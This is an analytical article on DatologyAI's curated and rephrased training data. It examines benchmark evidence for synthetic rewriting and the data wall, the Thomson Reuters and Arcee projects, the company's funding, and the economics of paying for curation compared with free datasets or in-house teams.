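The researchers trained models of three sizes and averaged their accuracy on 14 tests, with and without worked examples in the prompt. In the synthetic baselines, 40% of the training tokens were synthetic and the rest came from RedPajama.

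| Training data | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-CC synthetic | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb took 23.2 billion tokens to match the final score of a same-sized model trained on RedPajama, a 7.7-fold speedup, and 66.2 billion tokens to match one trained on Nemotron, a 2.7-fold speedup. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb also beat the 8-billion-parameter model trained on Cosmopedia.

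The comparison with Nemotron is the most informative, because RedPajama is a weak baseline and Cosmopedia is so small that it has to be repeated about 15 times to fill 40% of a trillion-token run. But BeyondWeb and Nemotron differ in their source pages as well as in how those pages were rewritten. None of the baselines used the same filtered DCLM text without rewriting, so it's unclear how much of BeyondWeb's lead comes from the rewriting and how much from a good choice of pages.

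Like the company's other multipliers, these speedups are based only on training tokens. Roberts and colleagues also count the compute used for rewriting, which is about 4 operations per rewriter parameter for each token, half for reading the original and half for writing the new version. Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, so when training an 8-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter rewriter adds two-thirds to the compute for each synthetic token, and a 3-billion-parameter rewriter adds a quarter.

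### Does rewriting beat rereading?

For the data wall, the most relevant part of the BeyondWeb paper is a set of smaller experiments. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, but the researchers varied how much of that was original web text:

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion web tokens, read twice | 45.5 |
| 20 billion web tokens, read once | 46.2 |
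| 10 billion web tokens, plus a model's continuations of them | 46.2 |
| 10 billion web tokens, plus rephrased versions of them | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

Training on a model's continuations of each passage was no better than training on the missing web text. Rephrasing the same pages raised accuracy by 3.7 points over training on them twice, and the full BeyondWeb method raised it by 4.9. Maini and colleagues conclude from these results that well-designed synthetic data can get past the data wall.

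The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Losing half the text lowered scores by only 0.7 points, so these models were hardly short of data. Rephrasing raised scores by about five times that much. Most of its benefit therefore had little to do with scarcity, and a developer with plenty of text would probably get it too. A test of the data wall would compare rephrasing with 16 or 40 passes over the same text, where repetition stops working. The rewriting model had also been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge of its own. The researchers acknowledge this problem for the continuations, and it applies to rephrasing as well.

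The paper's other experiments tested what makes rephrased text useful:

- **Style.** Less than 4% of RedPajama is conversational. Raising the share to 20% lifted accuracy from 43.2% to 44.0%, and raising it to 50% added only another 0.1 points. Matching the question-and-answer style of the tests therefore explains little of BeyondWeb's gain.
- **Source quality.** Rephrasing good pages worked slightly better than rephrasing random ones (49.2% against 48.6%). But without rephrasing, the mixture of good and random pages scored 45.6%, so rewriting made the random pages much more useful. For the data wall this may be the most important result, because it returns to the supply some of the text that a strict filter throws away.
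- **Rewriter size.** Accuracy was 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion. Among rewriters from four developers, the one with the lowest test scores of its own produced the best training text.
- **Diversity.** Over long runs, the advantage of datasets with a single style, such as question-and-answer rewrites, leveled off, while BeyondWeb's kept growing. This is weaker evidence than the rest because the datasets differed in more than their variety of styles.

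### Does synthetic text add anything, or does it do harm?

A rewritten page can only contain facts that come from the original page or the rewriter. A related worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the variety of human language. In 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model.

Defenders of rephrasing reply that each rewrite starts from a human document, which supplies the facts and the range of subjects. A model also doesn't learn everything in a text the first time it trains on it, so a second wording can teach it something that was already in the original.

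Independent studies mostly support this reply, with conditions. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study led from Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Models trained only on textbooks that a model wrote from keywords did worse than those trained on web text, and Kang and colleagues saw in them the patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

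Like DatologyAI, the researchers found limited value in large rewriters. A 70-billion-parameter model did no better than one with 8 billion. However, they compared against unfiltered web text, which makes the speedup look larger, and did not count the compute used for rewriting. They also studied only one round of synthetic training, while collapse is mainly a concern over many rounds, as the web fills with machine-written pages that later developers collect and rewrite again.

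Roberts and colleagues tested the claim that rewriting only passes on the rewriter's knowledge. For each model in the experiment, they trained a rewriter of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens of web text. They then taught it to follow rewriting instructions using a stronger model's rewrites of just 1,000 documents, so it had almost no outside knowledge to add. For models from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of originals and rewrites still beat the best run on the originals alone.

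The formula they fitted includes a penalty for repetition:

penalty = P × (1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R) × D/T − 1)

Here D is the number of training tokens, T the number of unique human-written tokens, R the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and P and s are fitted constants. The term (1 − R) × D/T is the number of passes over the human text, and the penalty is zero up to one pass. In the earlier example, with 1 trillion good tokens and a run of 4 trillion, the run makes four passes with no rewrites and two if half the training tokens are rewrites. A separate term accounts for rewrites being different from human text, so the best share of rewrites is usually below 100%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share rose from 13% with the smallest compute budget to 71% with the largest, which was equivalent to 24 passes.

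Rewrites helped with math and code at every budget, but on general question answering, plain repetition was slightly better until the budget exceeded the equivalent of six passes. Gains from rewriting were also smaller with DCLM, a stronger source. DatologyAI's customers, who pay for filtering as well as rewriting, may therefore find that the two gains overlap.

In a separate experiment with plentiful text, a 22-billion-parameter model trained on 32% rewrites predicted text better than the much smaller rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. It also beat a model of equal size trained on web text alone. But a third of its average gain over that model came from a single collection of computer code, and the rewriter had been trained on far more code than the web text contained. On ordinary web pages, the two models were nearly equal. Some of the benefit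 of rephrasing in practice therefore comes from knowledge in the rewriter's own training data.

### How far does the wall move?

Rewriting text postpones the data wall. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports the largest estimate. With its method, a limited set of human text is equivalent to up to 5.2 times as much unique text as it is with plain repetition. If that held for the largest models, it would delay the wall by about 20 months, with training sets growing 2.7-fold a year. The result comes from a 400-million-parameter model and 0.8 billion tokens of human text, so the delay for a large developer could be much shorter.

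Repeatedly rewriting the same pages also brings diminishing returns. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* found that near-duplicates become a problem in a public collection of rephrased web pages at about a tenth of the size at which they do in ordinary web text. This supports DatologyAI's emphasis on diversity. It also means that the 8 trillion synthetic tokens in the corpus behind *ÜberWeb* are probably worth less than 8 trillion new human-written ones.

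Other sources of progress may make the wall less important. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers with a fixed stock of text could gain the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute by enlarging their models before progress levels off. Epoch AI expects images, audio and video to expand the public stock tenfold or more, if models can learn enough from them. It also points to reasoning training, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check. It estimates that the Chinese lab DeepSeek turned tens of millions of human-made tokens into trillions of generated ones when it trained its R1 model. It therefore concludes that human text may run out before 2030 but that data as a whole will not.

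The shortage may instead move to data about specialized work. Web pages contain little of this data, however well a company rewrites them, and much of it is in the private records of businesses, the customers DatologyAI hopes to win. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems will invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. But Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* predicts that the need for real-world data will considerably slow the fastest scenarios for AI progress.

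## Who pays for curated data, and is it worth the price?

DatologyAI now wants to sell to businesses with private records, and investors have put about $158 million into the company. Amplify Partners led the $11.65 million seed round, which the company announced in February 2024. According to SiliconANGLE, the smaller backers included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Felicis Ventures led a $46 million Series A in May 2024. In *DatologyAI raises $46M Series A*, Morcos named Microsoft's venture fund M12 and the Amazon Alexa Fund among the new investors. The $100 million Series B in December 2026 valued the company at $1 billion.

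Recurring revenue was just under $3 million at the start of 2026. The valuation, set eleven months later, is more than 330 times that. If revenue had grown tenfold in between, the ratio would be about 33. Amazon's cloud marketplace lists a 12-month contract at $1 million, though the price is negotiable. At that price, three customers would more than cover the revenue at the start of the year, and the company would need 100 customers for its valuation to be ten times revenue.

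Hudson River Trading, a quantitative trading firm, is both a customer and an investor. Its purchase is therefore weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected buyer, although good results may have persuaded it to invest. Thomson Reuters, another customer, owns the news agency to which Morcos gave the range of 10 to 150 times.

### From saving compute to owning a model

DatologyAI's pitch has changed since its launch. In 2024 it offered "data curation as a service" to companies that were already training models and wasting compute on poor data. By December 2026, PYMNTS described a platform that helps companies build specialized models from their proprietary data. Many of these companies would otherwise pay a large lab for access to its models, so DatologyAI now has to compete with those labs as well as with other ways of preparing data.

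Customers run the current product, Curation Studio, themselves, in their own cloud accounts. According to DatologyAI's *Inside the data refinery*, they provide examples of the tasks they have in mind so that the software can shift the data toward those tasks. The software also sets a separate mixture for each phase of training. DatologyAI says presets make the software usable by beginners as well as experts.

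Keeping the data in place matters to a law publisher or a trading firm, whose records are valuable partly because competitors lack them. It also limits what outsiders can learn about the results, because the most relevant tests often use private documents and questions.

### The Thomson Reuters pilot

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, is the best-documented customer. Its team already adapted language models through post-training, and it hired DatologyAI to add mid-training, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

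For the pilot, DatologyAI prepared 100 billion tokens tailored to Thomson Reuters' legal work. The test model had 8 billion parameters and had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, so mid-training on the new data added less than 1% to its training. DatologyAI reports a 5% gain on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tests, and 2.5% on general tests. Thomson Reuters then put the model through its usual post-training, which raised scores on its private legal tests by more than 2.5 times as much as it had without mid-training.

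That last figure is hard to interpret without the scores. Suppose post-training alone raises the original model from 50 to 54, and mid-training alone raises it to 53. A gain 2.5 times as large as the original 4 points would be 10 points. The final score would be 63 if that gain is measured from the mid-trained model, or 60 if it is measured from the original, with 3 of the 10 points coming from mid-training itself. DatologyAI's description suggests that the gain is measured from the mid-trained model, but it gives only the ratio.

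A larger problem is the baseline, which is the same model before mid-training. DatologyAI describes no control in which that model was trained on 100 billion tokens of uncurated legal text. Training on that much legal text would probably help a general model with legal questions even if nobody had filtered or rephrased the text. The pilot is therefore good evidence for mid-training on legal data, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from curation.

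Two details count in DatologyAI's favor. General scores rose, even though training on a narrow field often makes a model worse at other tasks. Jonathan Schwarz, who heads AI research at Thomson Reuters, also said DatologyAI had only "minimal information about our evaluation suite", so it is less likely to have tuned the data to the private tests.

### What DatologyAI contributed to Thomson-1.0

The collaboration led to Thomson-1.0, which Thomson Reuters introduced in August 2026. *Thomson* describes how Chen, Parker and colleagues built the larger version from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model. They first changed how it answers politically contested questions, then mid-trained it on curated data, and finally post-trained it for legal research and other tasks.

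DatologyAI co-wrote the account of the data work. The candidate pool held over 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text, including contracts, court opinions, statutes, regulatory filings and decades of news. The final dataset had 200 billion tokens in three roughly equal parts:

- curated documents from Thomson Reuters' own collections
- synthetic text made by rephrasing those documents
- "replay" data, meaning general text, math and code that help the model keep its existing skills

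The rephrasing method was adapted from BeyondWeb. In one example, it turned a dense court opinion on prison transfers into a short lesson with the legal questions, the court's reasoning, and review questions with answers. The rewrite cut most citations but kept the names of the critical cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data can contain invented facts, a serious risk in legal work, and plan to address this in the next round of curation.

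The replay data was DatologyAI's own general-purpose mixture. AI Engineer's *AI training-data curation* describes the company as working with customers' data rather than selling or sourcing data, but in this project the company also supplied about a third of the training set.

That third is also the part that the researchers tested directly against a free alternative. In trial runs, they replaced public replay data derived from Dolmino, an open mid-training dataset, with DatologyAI's mixture. Average scores on three coding tests rose by 5.4 percentage points, and scores on two reading tests rose by 7.2 and 4.5 points. This is better evidence for curation than the pilot because both versions included replay data. However, Chen and colleagues write that curated replay data "has the potential" to bring these gains, and they highlight particular skills without giving an average over all the tests.

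The legal-text experiments compared models with and without mid-training. The models given milder mid-training, with smaller updates or fewer tokens, all trained on the curated mixture. After post-training, though, none of them beat a model that had skipped mid-training, on either legal or general tests.

The researchers got a benefit by training hard on the new data and then merging the result with the model from before mid-training:

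merged weights = (1 − λ) × old weights + λ × new weights

Here λ sets how much of the mid-trained model to keep. Thomson Reuters tried mid-training on 20 to 200 billion tokens at four learning rates (which set the size of each update), and merged each result in different proportions. The best combinations used strong training and a low λ. After the same amount of post-training, the resulting models beat the model without mid-training on both legal and general tests. The curated data therefore helped, but only with a training method that the company had to find by experiment.

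### How much of Thomson's improvement came from the data?

Thomson-1.0-Large averaged 78.5% on 24 tests, compared with 73.0% for the original Qwen model. About half of that increase came from two tests, one on political neutrality (up from 51.5% to 97.3%) and one on long documents (up from 53.0% to 75.3%). Most of each gain was already present in Snowdon, the version of Qwen that had been through only the first stage, before any legal mid-training.

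The legal scores also allow a rough comparison by stage, in percent:

| Legal test | Original Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Contract understanding | 68.4 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Average of all ten legal tests | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |

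The whole gain on LegalBench, the test that DatologyAI highlighted in the pilot, appeared before the legal data was added. The smaller Thomson model finished at 79.9% on the same test, slightly below its original Qwen model's 80.3%. A modern Qwen model's training may already cover most of what LegalBench tests, so a gain measured on an older or smaller model may not carry over.

The biggest gains after the first stage were on research reports and the Harvey benchmark, in which a model works through a long task with tools. Post-training targeted this kind of work. Mid-training may have made that post-training more effective, as DatologyAI found it did in the pilot, but the final scores don't show how much each stage contributed.

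Chen and colleagues also had experts compare Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in over 3,000 conversations, without knowing which system had written which answer. The experts preferred Thomson to each of the five. In this study, Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while the other systems could search only the web. The result shows the value of owning the data, but a company could get much of that value by giving a rented model access to the same databases.

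The GPUs for the final training run of Thomson-1.0-Large cost under $450,000, but total development cost about $40 million, including staff, experiments, legal experts and outside vendors. Most of that paid for research and infrastructure that Thomson Reuters can reuse, so the next model should cost much less. A company starting without a similar team should budget for far more than the final run.

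### Arcee and training from scratch

Arcee used DatologyAI for pretraining. Its Trinity Large model has 398 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens of the corpus behind *ÜberWeb*. DatologyAI says a team of about ten people built a model competitive with those of a 170-person team that had raised $2 billion. It also says the model processed 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

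Arcee's model shows that DatologyAI can deliver enough data for a large pretraining run and that developers were willing to use the result. It does not measure the benefit of curation, because Arcee's architecture, training methods and engineers also differed from those of its rivals, and usage on OpenRouter depends on price as well as quality.

### When does the fee pay for itself?

For a single training run, the saving is:

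net saving = B × (1 − 1/m) − K − F

B is the cost of training on baseline data, m the compute multiplier, K the cost of the computing used for curation, and F DatologyAI's fee. The example below applies the formula to runs the size of Thomson's mid-training and Trinity Large's pretraining. The amounts of training compute are estimates from the models' active parameters and token counts. All the prices and the multiplier are assumptions:

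- Computing costs $2 per 10¹⁸ operations, roughly an hour on a rented data-center GPU.
- The multiplier is 3, close to DatologyAI's result against the best free English dataset in its 2024 tests.
- The fee is the $1 million list price, although neither customer has disclosed what it paid.

| | Thomson-sized mid-training | Trinity-sized pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with curated data | 2.0 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
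| Cost with curated data | $40,000 | $2.7 million |
| Cost with baseline data | $120,000 | $8.0 million |
| Compute saved | $80,000 | $5.3 million |
| Computing for curation (assumed) | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Fee | $1 million | $1 million |
| Net result | −$940,000 | +$3.8 million |

The small run cannot justify the fee on compute savings alone, because even free training would save only $120,000. The large run would save well over the fee, though DatologyAI would probably charge more for it. According to the marketplace listing, the price depends on factors such as the amount of data and the number of models.

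If curation takes a further 10% of the baseline cost, the baseline run at which a $1 million fee breaks even depends on the multiplier as follows:

| Compute multiplier | Break-even cost of the baseline run |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | $15 million |
| 1.5 | $4.3 million |
| 3 | $1.8 million |
| 6 | $1.4 million |
| 150 | $1.1 million |

Raising the multiplier from 3 to 150 changes the break-even point by less than $700,000, because a threefold speedup already removes two-thirds of the training bill. The difference between 1.2 and 3 matters far more. So whether DatologyAI's data is much better than what a customer could get for free matters more to that customer than whether the company's largest claims are true.

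Several runs can share one contract, which lowers the break-even point for each. A team that trains five models on the same data in a year would break even at a baseline cost of about $350,000 per run at a multiplier of 3, even if each run had its own curation costs of 10%. Curated data may also save money after training. If it allows a company to use a model half the size, and running the larger one would cost $3 million a year, the company saves about $1.5 million a year. These figures are also invented, but they show why a heavily used model could justify the fee even if its training was cheap.

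Companies such as Thomson Reuters are mainly paying for a better model. At list price, the fee would be 2.5% of the $40 million development cost. A modest improvement in legal work could be worth that much, but the company would need to know that the improvement came from curation and that a cheaper dataset would not have produced it.

### Free data, in-house teams and AI agents

The cheapest alternative is a public dataset. NVIDIA gives away Nemotron-CC and its data-curation toolkit, NeMo Curator, and DCLM is also free. DatologyAI's data outperformed Nemotron-CC's synthetic text and DCLM in its own tests, but each improvement in the free datasets reduces the advantage DatologyAI can charge for. Free datasets are least useful to companies whose value lies in private documents. For those companies, the main competition is the free tools, which a capable engineering team can also run in its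 own cloud.

A customer can do much of this work itself, as Thomson Reuters did for post-training. Its researchers built a system that selects documents, generates nine kinds of questions from them and checks the answers against the documents. They also used an automated search to choose the mixture of post-training data. A team with those skills could probably take over more of the work on mid-training data, particularly after two projects with DatologyAI.

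AI agents could make it easier for companies to build a good curation pipeline themselves. Much of curation research consists of proposing a recipe, training a small model on the result, checking its scores and trying again. An agent that writes code and runs experiments can do each of these steps, so companies may need fewer specialists. That could lower the prices DatologyAI can charge, although it can use the same agents to improve its own recipes.

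The hard part is choosing a reliable measure of success. When preparing for Thomson, the researchers scored twelve checkpoints of an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training, to find tests on which scores rose steadily as the model read more text. Fewer than a third of the tests had a rank correlation above 0.7 between score and training tokens (1 would mean that every later checkpoint scored higher). An agent that optimized for the other tests could waste a lot of compute on random variation in scores.

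### The case for buying

DatologyAI argues that it has already paid for this trial and error. It says it has run hundreds of thousands of experiments, and that a new customer gets the results without repeating them. The Thomson project gives this some support. The researchers developed the recipe on two small open models, using public text in place of the confidential documents, and found that changes in curation had similar effects on base models and on models that had already been post-trained. If recipes transfer this well between customers, DatologyAI can spread its research costs over many contracts.

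Staff costs strengthen the argument for buying. Four data researchers at an assumed $400,000 a year each would cost $1.6 million a year, which is more than the list price even before the cost of their experiments. Buying makes most sense for a company that has valuable data and trains models regularly but is too small to keep such a team busy. The largest AI labs can spread a team's cost over much bigger training runs, and a company that trains one small model may do well enough with free tools.

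A buyer can also test the benefit before signing, which would be worth doing because the fees on the AWS listing are nonrefundable. The customer could run the control missing from the Thomson Reuters pilot by training the same model on the same number of tokens, using its own legal text after only basic cleaning. At the computing price assumed above, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens costs about $10,000, roughly 1% of the list price.
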